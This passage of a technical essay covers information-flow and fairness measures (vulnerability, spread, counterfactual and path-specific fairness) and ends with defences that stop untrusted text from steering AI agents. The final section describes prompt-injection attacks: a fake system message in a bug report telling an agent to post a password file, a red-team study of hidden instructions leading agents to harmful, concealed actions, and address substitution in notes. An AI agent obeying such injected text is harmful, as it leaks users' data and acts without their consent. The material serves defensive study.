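| Age-only | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Score-only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two-threshold | 8 | 2 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The score-only program's V is 0.10, the chance of guessing which of ten age groups an applicant belongs to without any information. Even the age-only program raises V to just 0.20, because a yes-or-no decision reveals little about the applicant's age group. S is easier to interpret because it is the share of applicants whose outcome age can decide, which is 20 percent in the two-threshold program.

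S depends on the applicants as well as the program. Teuber and Beckert repeated the calculation for the two-threshold program after raising the share of applicants who score 6 or 7, the scores at which it distinguishes by age, from 20 to 30 percent. The counting formula needs equally likely inputs, so they used 100 input values and assigned 30 of them to those two scores. The count is then 70 + 2 × 30 = 130, V is 130/1,000 = 0.13, and S is 0.3.

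S also detects discrimination that does not show up in acceptance rates. The lender that accepts half of each gender, but accepts one gender only at the loan amounts where it rejects the other, has an S of 1 because gender decides the outcome at every amount.

### Outputs with more than two values

In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) apply information-flow measures to one person at a time. They run a neural network on every combination of protected attributes, keeping the person's other attributes fixed, and group the combinations that produce nearly the same score. Their example has 16 combinations of sex, race and age. For one person, the scores form four groups of four combinations each. For another, they form five groups, containing 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 combinations.

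An attacker who sees the score guesses the right combination with probability 4/16 for Kim and 5/16 for Lee, so the network treats Lee worse as measured by vulnerability. Shannon entropy gives the opposite ranking, because the network uses 2 bits of protected information for Kim and 1.875 for Lee. Neither measure depends on how far apart the scores are, so five slightly different scores can rank as more influence than two that separate approval from refusal.

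If an AI agent makes no random choices and the user's request is fixed, the number of classes is the number of different actions that a stranger can cause by changing the wording of a message. Restricting the stranger's influence to one yes-or-no answer limits that number to two.

### Models that sample their answers

A language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. The basic definition allows the random draws to be treated as part of u, but this can be stricter than necessary. For example, a program might toss a fair coin and approve younger applicants on heads and older ones on tails. With the coin fixed, age determines who is approved, so the program violates the equation even though every applicant has a 50 percent chance of approval.

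Probabilistic noninterference compares those chances instead. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) credits the original formulation to Gray. In the notation used here, it requires that for all g₁, g₂ and u, and every output d,

Pr[P(g₁, u) = d] = Pr[P(g₂, u) = d].

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a version of this property for a programming language in which developers can write AI agents. They measure any shortfall by total variation distance, which they call statistical distance:

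```
Δ = ½ · Σ over d  |Pr[P(g₁,u) = d] − Pr[P(g₂,u) = d]|
```

Δ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no output in common. Suppose an email agent has three possible next actions, with these probabilities for two messages from a stranger:

| Next action | Ordinary message | Message with a prompt injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the mail | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
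| Ask the user a question | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Send money | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so Δ is 0.10. If both messages were equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's action could correctly guess which one it had read with probability (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55. This is only slightly better than chance, yet the injection makes a payment eight times as likely. Total variation distance gives every action the same weight, so a rule about payments should also limit the change in the probability of a payment.

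Testers usually have to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, and they can easily miss rare actions. An agent that sends money in 3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of never sending it in 100 runs.

Another difficulty is that any edit to a prompt may change a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of changing, say, a person's gender with the effect of a harmless rewording. If the two effects are about the same size, the tester cannot attribute the difference to gender. The comparison helps to identify the cause, but under a strict rule, any change in the output distribution when the barred input changes is still a violation.

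Researchers can also run the guessing test directly. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them to write a story. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and tried to match a word to the right story. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The stories leaked the secrets, and within two model families larger models leaked much more. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also found that harmless outputs carry information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. Success in such a test shows that the secret influenced the output, but failure is weaker evidence that it had no influence, since a better guesser might still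 find a pattern.

Runs that never finish complicate the definition. Garby and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their language, which allows the barred input to affect whether a run finishes. The guarantee requires that the two output distributions could be made identical by assigning outputs to some or all of the unfinished runs. The distance between them is then at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 4 percent of runs fail to finish with one message and 10 percent with another, Δ is at most 0.07. For programs that always finish, the distributions must be identical.

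A small leak in each run can add up. Garby and colleagues describe an agent system that blocks a run when it violates the security policy, but the surrounding software then retries the run. Whether a run was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can keep triggering new runs can extract the whole secret.

### Average and worst case

Because S is an average, it can be small even when a few people face certain refusal. Suppose a lender changes the score-only program so that it refuses every older applicant with a score of exactly 10 but still approves every younger applicant with that score. If only one applicant in 1,000 has that score, S is 0.001. Another program might lower every older applicant's chance of approval by one percentage point. Its S is 0.01, ten times as high.

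Worst-case influence is the largest gap at any u. It is 1 for the program with the exception at score 10 and 0.01 for the other program. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) expresses probabilistic noninterference similarly, as the largest difference in output probabilities between runs with the same permitted inputs. If every u can occur, S is zero exactly when worst-case influence is zero, but when both are above zero they can rank programs in opposite orders.

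V also averages over the program's outputs. The password checker's V is 2/3, but an attacker who receives a yes knows the password for certain. Alvim and colleagues note that a pessimist might instead take the maximum over outputs, which is 1 here.

The difference between average and worst-case influence matters in trained models too. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Changing a Black person's recorded race to white raised the predicted probability of a high income by 0.03 on average, but they estimated that the largest increase in the next 1,000 cases would be 0.42. A common method for reducing bias then cut a standard measure of the average gap between the groups from 0.05 to 0.02 but raised the estimated largest increase to 0.80.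 Across their experiments, such methods significantly increased worst-case discrimination in 35 percent of cases.

These worst-case figures are extrapolated from the largest gaps in generated test cases, using statistical methods for rare extremes such as a summer's highest temperature. They can expose a problem that the average misses, but they cannot rule out a larger gap.

### Choosing a measure for a rule

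For a rule that protects a secret, V is the natural measure. It should be calculated from the secret's real distribution and compared with the chance of a blind guess. The measure also has to match what the attacker can do. If a login page allows five attempts an hour, the chance of success within five guesses is more relevant than the chance in one. Alvim and colleagues conclude that no single measure suits every situation, and describe a general version of vulnerability that can allow several guesses, reward partly correct ones or penalize wrong ones.

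When a rule forbids discrimination in a yes-or-no decision, S helps compare versions of a program and find the violations that affect the most applicants. For a deployed model, auditors can estimate a related measure, quantitative input influence, by changing inputs and recording the answers. But a rule that protects each individual, such as the EU's insurance rule, needs a worst-case limit, because a low average does not excuse discrimination against any one applicant. The outcome under the EU rule is a premium, so S does not apply directly, and the appropriate measure is the largest difference in price between a man and a woman with the same permitted inputs.

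Regulation B's rule on age needs a one-sided measure because it allows lenders to favor applicants aged 62 or over. S counts a gap in favor of these applicants the same as a gap against them. A suitable measure would count only cases where a younger applicant has a better chance than an otherwise identical applicant aged 62 or over.

For an agent that reads strangers' messages, the average influence of ordinary mail is a poor guide to security, because an attacker chooses the wording. The limit on influence should apply to the worst message anyone could write and to the specific action the rule protects. It should also account for repeated attempts. If each malicious message has an independent 8 percent chance of triggering a payment, ten messages have about a 57 percent chance of triggering at least one.

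## Tracing influence through causes: permitted and forbidden paths

Noninterference and fairness spread both miss any influence the barred input has already had on the other inputs. In the toy loan model, for example, age affects the credit score through the applicant's address.

To count that influence, an analyst combines the program P with a causal model. Let b be one person's background factors, and let Q(g, b) be the decision that person would receive if their group were g. The model's equations turn g and b into the program's inputs, and P turns those inputs into a decision.

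Teuber and Beckert make every whole-number income from 0 to 9 equally likely in the loan model. The rank of the zip code is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3 for applicants below age group 6, and from −1 to 5 for older ones. The score is still the income plus the rank. Each person's b contains two separately drawn ranks, one for each age range.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In the notation used here, their definition requires that for every group g₁ and inputs u that occur together, every other group g₂ and every decision d,

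Pr[Q(g₁, B) = d | G = g₁, U = u] = Pr[Q(g₂, B) = d | G = g₁, U = u].

Both sides describe the same people, those who really belong to g₁ and have inputs u. The background factors B are random because a person's inputs rarely reveal all of them.

To check the definition, take a younger applicant with a score of 5, whom the score-only program refuses.

1. Infer the background factors. A score of 5 could come from an income of 2 and a rank of 3, an income of 3 and a rank of 2, and so on up to an income of 8 and a rank of −3. These seven combinations are equally likely.
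2. Set the age group to 6 and leave the income alone.
3. Recompute the score. The older rank can take seven values, which gives 49 equally likely combinations of income and rank. In 34 of them the new score is at least 6.

The applicant's actual chance of approval is 0, but it would have been 34/49, or about 69 percent, if the applicant had been in the older group. The score-only program is therefore not counterfactually fair under this model.

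A program that uses only inputs unaffected by the barred one always satisfies the definition, but such inputs can be hard to find. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students and assumed that race and sex affected every available score, which left no scores they could use directly. They instead calculated how far each student's admission test score and college grades differed from what race and sex predicted, and used those differences. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

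### Permitting some paths and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness forbids every route from the barred input to the decision, which is often more than the rule's author wants. The University of California, Berkeley, once faced allegations of sex bias because it rejected a higher share of female than male graduate applicants. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) treats the effect of gender through choice of department as fair. Its definition requires each person's decision to stay the same when the barred attribute is changed only along the unfair paths.

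Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, place the limit on an average instead. Suppose gender affects a hiring decision both directly and through job-related qualifications M. Write Y(g, M(g′)) for the decision when the employer sees gender g but the applicant has the qualifications they would have had with gender g′. The average direct effect of changing gender from 0 to 1 is

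E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

Nabi and Shpitser explain this kind of mixed case with a nicotine patch, which gives someone with a non-smoker's lungs a smoker's dose of nicotine. They also connect the formula to a 1996 US appeals court opinion on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

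Opposite effects on different people can average to 0, so Kusner and colleagues apply their requirement to each individual.

Whoever writes the rule has to decide which paths are acceptable, and that depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that a construction firm may let gender influence hiring through a test of physical strength, but not through the applicant's number of children. An accountancy firm would have no such reason to test strength. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) apply the same reasoning to a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls justify a visit. They would forbid race from directly affecting that decision, but think it may be acceptable for race to affect it through behavior that predicts abuse. For the later decision to separate a child from its family, they would also forbid the path from race through the hotline's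 decision.

### A path-specific counterfactual, step by step

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, use an invented college to show how the calculation works. The admissions committee sees only an applicant's race and test score. The arrows in their graph point from causes to effects:

```
race          → opportunities
opportunities → preparation
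opportunities → test score
preparation   → test score
race          → decision
test score    → decision
```

"Opportunities" means access to good education before college. The committee accepts that race may influence its decision through preparation, because preparation matters for academic success. It also accepts the direct arrow from race to the decision, which allows affirmative action. It wants to forbid the path that runs from race through opportunities directly to the test score. That path might reflect coaching for the test or cultural bias in its questions.

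The model has two racial groups, a₀ and a₁, and a₁ has fewer opportunities on average. With the constants that Nilforoshan and colleagues chose, the equations are

```
opportunities = 1 + own factor    (group a₀)
opportunities = 0 + own factor    (group a₁)
preparation   = opportunities + own factor
test score    = 50 + 4 × opportunities + 4 × preparation
                + opportunities × preparation + 7 × own factor
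```

Each equation has its own background factor, which varies from person to person. For example, an applicant in group a₁ might have factors of 0 for opportunities, 1 for preparation and 0 for the test.

| | Actual | Race changed on the forbidden path only | Race changed on every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities, as they affect the test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunities, as they affect preparation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
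| Preparation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test score | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| Race the committee sees | a₁ | a₁ | a₀ |

The middle column is the path-specific counterfactual. The test equation uses the new value for opportunities, but preparation keeps its old value and the committee still sees the applicant's real race. If the college admits everyone with a score of at least 57, it rejects this applicant but would have admitted them if their race had been changed only on the forbidden path.

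The combined influence of two paths may not equal the sum of their separate influences. Changing race only on the path through preparation raises the score by 4 points, and changing it only on the forbidden path raises it by 5. Changing it on both raises the score by 10 rather than 9, because the test equation multiplies opportunities by preparation.

### The link with noninterference

Teuber and Beckert prove that counterfactual fairness is noninterference for a larger program. A yes-or-no program P that makes no random choices is counterfactually fair under a causal model exactly when, for all g₁ and g₂ and every b that can occur,

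Q(g₁, b) = Q(g₂, b).

This is the original equation with Q in place of P and the background factors in place of u. It follows from counterfactual fairness because the program gives everyone in group g₁ with inputs u the same answer, so that answer has probability 1. Counterfactual fairness then requires it to have probability 1 in group g₂ as well, so every b consistent with those inputs must lead to the same answer. Conversely, if changing the group never changes Q for any b, the two probabilities must be equal.

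An analyst can therefore write the causal model as a few lines of code, attach them to the decision program, and check noninterference with existing tools. The same tools can calculate the fairness spread for Q, which is the share of people who would have received a different answer in at least one other group.

To permit a path, the analyst holds its variable fixed. For example, if address may count towards a loan because the applicant's house is the collateral, the zip-code rank z becomes an extra input, and the condition is

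Q(g₁, b, z) = Q(g₂, b, z),

where z can take only values that fit the person's actual group and background factors. Age can then no longer change the decision through address, so any remaining difference must come from another path. In the college example, the analyst would hold preparation and the race seen by the committee at their actual values.

### The loan programs with address as a cause

Adding the model to the loan programs reverses their order. Teuber and Beckert report these spreads:

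| Assumption about address | Score-only | Two-threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Age does not affect it | 0 | 0.2 |
| Age affects it, and the rule forbids that path | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Age affects it, and the rule permits that path | 0 | 0.19 |

The figure of 0.27 matches a score-only program that approves scores of 8 or more. With the cutoff of 6 used so far, the spread is 138/490, or 0.28. The two programs rank in the same order with either cutoff.

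The two-threshold program does better in the middle row because it partly corrects for address. Older applicants live in areas ranked 2 higher on average, and the program requires 2 more points from them. At an income of 5, younger and older applicants each pass with three of the seven possible ranks. Age still changes some individual answers because the person's two ranks are drawn separately. The chance that one passes and the other fails is 2 × 3/7 × 4/7, or 24/49. Averaging this chance over all ten incomes gives 0.23.

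When the rule permits the path through address, the correction is no longer justified. The score-only program gives the same answer at every age once income and address are fixed. The two-threshold program still treats the ages differently whenever income and rank add up to 6 or 7, which happens for 19 percent of applicants.

The program's code is the same in every row of the table. Readers told that the two-threshold program has a lower spread than the score-only one also need to know that the comparison treats address as a forbidden path.

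### An insurance rule that has to read gender

Reading the barred input can even be necessary for counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, but members of one racial group also prefer them for reasons unrelated to their driving. A price based only on color overcharges that group, and the insurer may need to use race to correct it.

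Teuber and Beckert analyze a version with gender and engine power. Gender is 0 or 1, and aggressiveness is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness. The model is

```
engine power  = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness
```

and the insurer wants to raise the premium when the predicted risk exceeds 12.

A rule based only on engine power has a spread of 0.36. Changing gender from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the engine power, the same amount as an increase of 3/8 in aggressiveness. Drivers within that distance of the cutoff pay more or less depending on their gender. (The exact calculation gives 0.375, while the published figure comes from a version of the program that works with whole numbers.)

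A rule that also uses gender can subtract gender's effect on engine power. Engine power − 3 × gender equals 8 × aggressiveness, so the insurer can calculate the accident risk as 2.5 × (engine power − 3 × gender). The result depends only on aggressiveness, which gender does not affect, and the rule's spread is 0.

That rule violates the original form of noninterference, because two drivers of different genders with identical cars can pay different premiums. For the same reason, it would conflict with the EU's ban on sex-based differences in individual premiums. The rule based on engine power alone might fail the European Commission's test for correlated factors, because in this model engine power is only a sign of aggressive driving.

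### When data cannot reveal the effect of a path

The examples so far come with their equations. For a real population, an analyst has to estimate the effects from data, and no amount of data is enough to determine the effect along some paths. Statisticians call such an effect not identifiable.

One cause is a recanting witness, a variable where a forbidden path and a permitted path separate after following the same route from the barred input. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl named this pattern in 2005, in the work that *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) cites as the original paper on path-specific effects. In the college graph, opportunities are a recanting witness because one path goes from them directly to the test and another goes through preparation. The calculation requires the same applicant to have one value of opportunities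 for the test and a different value for preparation, but no applicant has both values.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose half the schools attended by each racial group teach syllabus 1 and the other half teach syllabus 2. Students learn their school's syllabus, take the exam that matches the school, and pass if it covers what they learned. Everyone passes. Now consider two possible models:

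- Race makes no difference to which syllabus an applicant's school teaches.
- If an applicant's race had been different, they would always have attended a school with the other syllabus.

Both models predict the same data, because each group has the same mix of schools in both. Even an experiment that could assign people's race would not tell the models apart. To find the effect of race along the path from school directly to exam, the analyst changes the exam but keeps what the student has learned. Under the first model nothing changes and everyone still passes, while under the second everyone takes the wrong exam and fails.

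Nilforoshan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that race shifts every applicant's opportunities by exactly 1. Anyone applying the method to real applicants would have to defend a similar assumption.

Unrecorded common causes create a similar difficulty. If family wealth affects both an applicant's qualifications and the outcome, and the analyst has no record of it, the analyst may be unable to separate the direct effect of race from its effect through qualifications. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring wealth or a reliable substitute for it. Failing that, the analyst could limit the combined effect of a larger group of paths, if that effect is identifiable. This protects people only if the effects all point in the same direction, since otherwise a harmful effect could cancel a helpful one. In some cases, the analyst can also calculate a range that must contain the unknown effect.

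Other researchers had proposed deleting arrows from the graph until the effect became identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser reject this as "redefining success", because a correction for an altered model guarantees nothing about the real population. They would rather have a method fail openly than apply an improper correction that leaves discrimination in place. This seems the right standard for certifying fairness, although it may leave an organization without a certificate for the paths it cares about most.

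### What a wrong model does to the verdict

A missing arrow can completely hide discrimination. In an invented example from Nabi and Shpitser, the barred input is a criminal conviction. Half the people in the data are men. Nearly all the men and almost none of the women have convictions, and the employer prefers men.

| | Convicted | Not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job for men | 6% | 20% |
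| Chance of a job for women | 1% | 5% |
| Overall rate in the data | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| Rate if convictions were assigned at random | 3.5% | 12.5% |

A conviction greatly reduces anyone's chance of a job. People with convictions are still hired at a slightly higher overall rate, because most of them are men, whom the employer prefers. An analyst whose graph left out the arrow from gender to conviction would take this small difference as the effect of a conviction and clear the employer.

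The loan example also shows that a fairness result can depend on an untestable assumption, which is a less obvious danger. Teuber and Beckert draw a person's younger and older zip-code ranks separately. Suppose instead that the older rank is always the younger rank plus 2. Both versions produce the same mix of incomes, addresses and scores in each age group, so no survey could tell them apart. But in the new version, each person would score exactly 2 points more as an older applicant than as a younger one, and the two-threshold program requires exactly 2 more points from older applicants. Its spread therefore falls from 0.23 to 0, and it becomes counterfactually fair.

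Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable. Once a model has passed the tests that are possible, they advise treating whatever the data cannot test as conjecture and revising it when new evidence appears. If experts disagree about the model, a designer can look for a program that is approximately fair under all the competing versions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) likewise warns that fairness rules that conflict with the actual causal relationships can produce misleading and undesirable results.

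A report of counterfactual fairness should therefore include the equations as well as the graph. The two versions for the loan programs have the same graph, in which age affects address and address affects the score, but the two-threshold program is fair under one version and unfair under the other.

### Whether race or gender can be a cause

To test ordinary noninterference, an analyst only has to change a field in an application. A causal analysis depends on what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group, and critics doubt that this question has a clear meaning for race or gender. Nilforoshan and colleagues quote the statistician Paul Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation", and note that an analyst has to specify what changing someone's race would involve.

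Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann developed a deeper version of the objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal graph treats sex as a separate trait that produces social effects, such as what a person studies or how others treat them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, changing a person's sex in a model while holding those features fixed, or varying the features one path at a time, changes the meaning of the category.

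Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, since claims of unfairness rely on plausible causal chains from these attributes to outcomes. Another reply is to study what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers have sent employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races, which changes the perceived race without changing the applicant.

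The résumé experiments answer the objection well for the direct path, but not for the effect of race through schooling or neighborhood, because changing the name on a résumé doesn't change where someone grew up. Kusner and colleagues' reply covers those longer paths, but it requires the analyst to say which changes the model stands for. A rule's author could partly meet the objection by naming those changes, for example by asking what would happen if the applicant had attended a school with more funding. That question is clearer but narrower than one about the applicant's race.

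### A theorem against causal fairness rules

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of these rules. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the same budget that every stakeholder prefers. In the college example, the budget is the share of applicants the college can admit. All stakeholders want to admit people who will graduate, but they place different nonnegative weights on admitting members of the underrepresented group a₁.

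Their theorem states that, for almost every population, any policy satisfying path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This includes counterfactual fairness as the case where every path is forbidden. The theorem has several assumptions:

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another.
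- Every group can contain applicants worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, with no large cluster of applicants who have exactly the same value. The same must be true of the values they would have if their group were changed along the forbidden paths.
- The fairness rule compares people within a finite number of categories, at least two of which can contain members of every group.

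"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as a dart hitting one exact point on a board.

The proof starts from the fact that every efficient policy uses one cutoff for each group. A causal fairness rule imposes more equations than those few cutoffs can normally satisfy. If a policy happens to satisfy them all, even a tiny change in the population will mean that it no longer does.

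In a simulation with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them, the best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness admitted every applicant with probability one half, whatever their test score. The best policy that forbade only the direct path from opportunities to the test did the same.

### Why everyone gets the same odds

This lottery follows from one form of path-specific fairness, in which the rule must hold separately for each combination of race and test score that the committee can see. Counterfactual fairness always has this form. The argument also assumes that an applicant with any given score could have had any other score if their race had been changed along the forbidden paths.

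The rule requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. For the applicants with the highest chance, that average must equal the maximum. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that chance too. The rule then requires every remaining applicant to have the same chance.

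The loan model has the same problem. For a given income, an older applicant's score can take any of seven values, and counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for all of them. The ranges for neighboring incomes overlap, so every score must get the same decision. A program whose only inputs are age group and score must therefore approve everyone, refuse everyone, or run a lottery in which everyone has the same odds.

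Nilforoshan and colleagues describe conditions under which the result changes. If the committee also sees an applicant's age, and race does not affect age, admission may depend on age but still not on test score. If changing race would shift every score by the same constant, the college can set cutoffs that differ by that constant, which is why the two-threshold program becomes fair when the older zip-code rank is always 2 higher. The result also does not apply if the rule requires equality only on average within broader categories, as in Nabi and Shpitser's version. Policies that satisfy that version can use test scores, but they are usually still Pareto dominated.

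The theorem is a serious warning for a college whose only aims are more graduates and a more diverse class. It is a weaker argument against someone who objects to the forbidden influence itself. The theorem assumes that each stakeholder values a policy by adding up the values of the people it admits, so a stakeholder who cares whether two applicants received equal treatment is left out. The efficient policies also depend on group membership, because they can use a different cutoff for each group. Regulation B would not allow a US lender to set separate cutoffs by race, even if every stakeholder preferred the result.

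Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing a policy by its expected consequences and openly including any preference for diversity among the goals. They acknowledge that this still requires estimating the causal effects of each decision and finding out what people value.

### The accuracy lost on each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that causal fairness usually reduces accuracy and measure how much of the loss comes from blocking each path. They start with the most accurate unrestricted predictor, remove the barred attribute's effect along one path at a time, and record the increase in error and the reduction in the gap between groups.

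Their simplest model has a barred attribute X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a permitted input W that depends on X, and an outcome Y that depends on both. With every coefficient set to 1, the equations are

```
W = X + noise
Y = X + W + noise
```

If the noise in W has a variance of 1, the best prediction is X + W, and the average prediction differs by 2 between the groups. Removing the direct path leaves W as the prediction. The gap falls to 1, and the mean squared error rises by 0.5. Removing the path through W as well leaves a prediction of 0 for everyone, which closes the gap but adds another 2.5 to the error. (The formula printed in the paper halves one term and would give 2.)

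These losses of accuracy depend on which path is removed first. If it is the path through W, each removal adds 1.5 to the loss. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average over all possible orders, which gives a loss of 1 for the direct path and 2 for the path through W. Each path accounts for half of the gap, so removing the direct path narrows the gap twice as much per unit of accuracy lost.

The paper applies the method to 2018 US census data and a hypothetical government tool for setting salaries. Gender can affect the predicted salary directly or through family status, education and type of work. Removing the indirect effect lowered accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect reduced the gender gap most for each unit of accuracy lost. The hypothetical design team chooses to remove only the direct effect.

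Nabi and Shpitser trained a model to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They permitted race to have an effect through prior convictions but kept race's direct effect close to zero. This constraint lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Leaving race out of the model lowered it more, to 64.0 percent.

Measurements like these could matter in court. US employment law sometimes lets an employer keep a practice that disadvantages one group if the business needs it, and Plečko and Bareinboim report that some rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as part of such a defense. For example, an employer that wanted to keep using education to predict performance could show how much accuracy it would lose by removing only that path. The estimate would still depend on the causal model, and the other side could challenge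 any arrow in it.

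## Building an AI agent whose actions untrusted text cannot choose

The designer of an AI agent builds the agent's causal paths and can leave some out, whereas an analyst studying a human population can only estimate the paths that exist. To keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, the designer removes the path that runs from that text, through the planner, to the choice of a tool call.

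A language model cannot guarantee this on its own. It writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one from all the text before it, including the user's request and the stranger's email. Any token it reads may therefore affect any token it writes. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions inside an email, but nothing in the model's structure forces its output to be the same for every wording of that email.

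Attackers can find wordings that work. The security company Gray Swan had 464 people attack 13 leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by hiding instructions in data that agents read. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. In three weeks, the participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the end. Newer models may resist better, but even one untrusted message that changes the agent's action violates noninterference.

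The guarantee therefore has to come from the ordinary software around the model. That software can let the planner read untrusted text and then block any tool call the text might have influenced, or it can keep the text away from the planner. The systems below combine both approaches.

### Taint tracking in the agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The software sends the conversation so far to the model, the model replies with a tool call, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Taint tracking attaches a label to every item and checks each call before it runs:

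```
conversation := the user's request      label: trusted, public
repeat
    call := model(conversation)         label: same as the conversation
    if the call breaks the policy, block it or ask the user
    result := run(call)                 label: join of the call's label and

the labels of the data it read
    add the result to the conversation  label: join of the two labels
until the model gives its final answer
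```

The join of two labels is the least label that covers both, as in Denning's lattice. Joining trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data. A confidentiality label can be a list of people allowed to read the data, and the join keeps only the people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email, which includes sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet. A reply written after reading both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

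The model's output takes the label of the whole conversation because the software cannot track which parts the model used. The label rises as soon as untrusted text arrives, so it covers everything the model does afterward, including a decision to do nothing. This avoids the mistake in the monitor that Fenton's program defeated.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) traces an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. A stranger's report ends with a fake system message containing instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The last row of the table shows a different attack, in which the message contains instructions to overwrite one of the project's files.

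| Tool call | Label of the result | Label of the conversation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| Read the password file | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
| Post a comment | | untrusted, private | blocked, because comments may contain only public data |
| Overwrite a project file | | untrusted | blocked, because this tool accepts only trusted data |

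The software blocks the last two calls even if the message has completely fooled the model.

The conversation's label can only become more restrictive, so once the agent has read one stranger's email, it cannot make any protected call for the rest of the run, even one the user requested at the start. This drawback, a severe case of label creep, is the main reason to keep untrusted text out of the planner's conversation.

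### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The software developer Simon Willison proposed using two models, as Willison (2023) explains in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model acts as the planner and can call tools, but it reads only trusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system takes these steps:

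1. The planner requests the latest email and gives the result a name, VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it. The planner's conversation contains only the name.
3. The planner requests a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
5. The planner tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An injection in the email can take over the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, which the planner never reads. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

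Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if even one programming mistake lets raw text reach the planner. A manipulated summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so anyone who can plant text in the notes can replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document, even though the agent calls the same tools.

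Their system, CaMeL, also tracks where each argument comes from. Its planner reads only the user's request and turns it into a program, written in a restricted version of Python, before the agent reads any other data. A request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder becomes roughly

```
email   = get_last_email()
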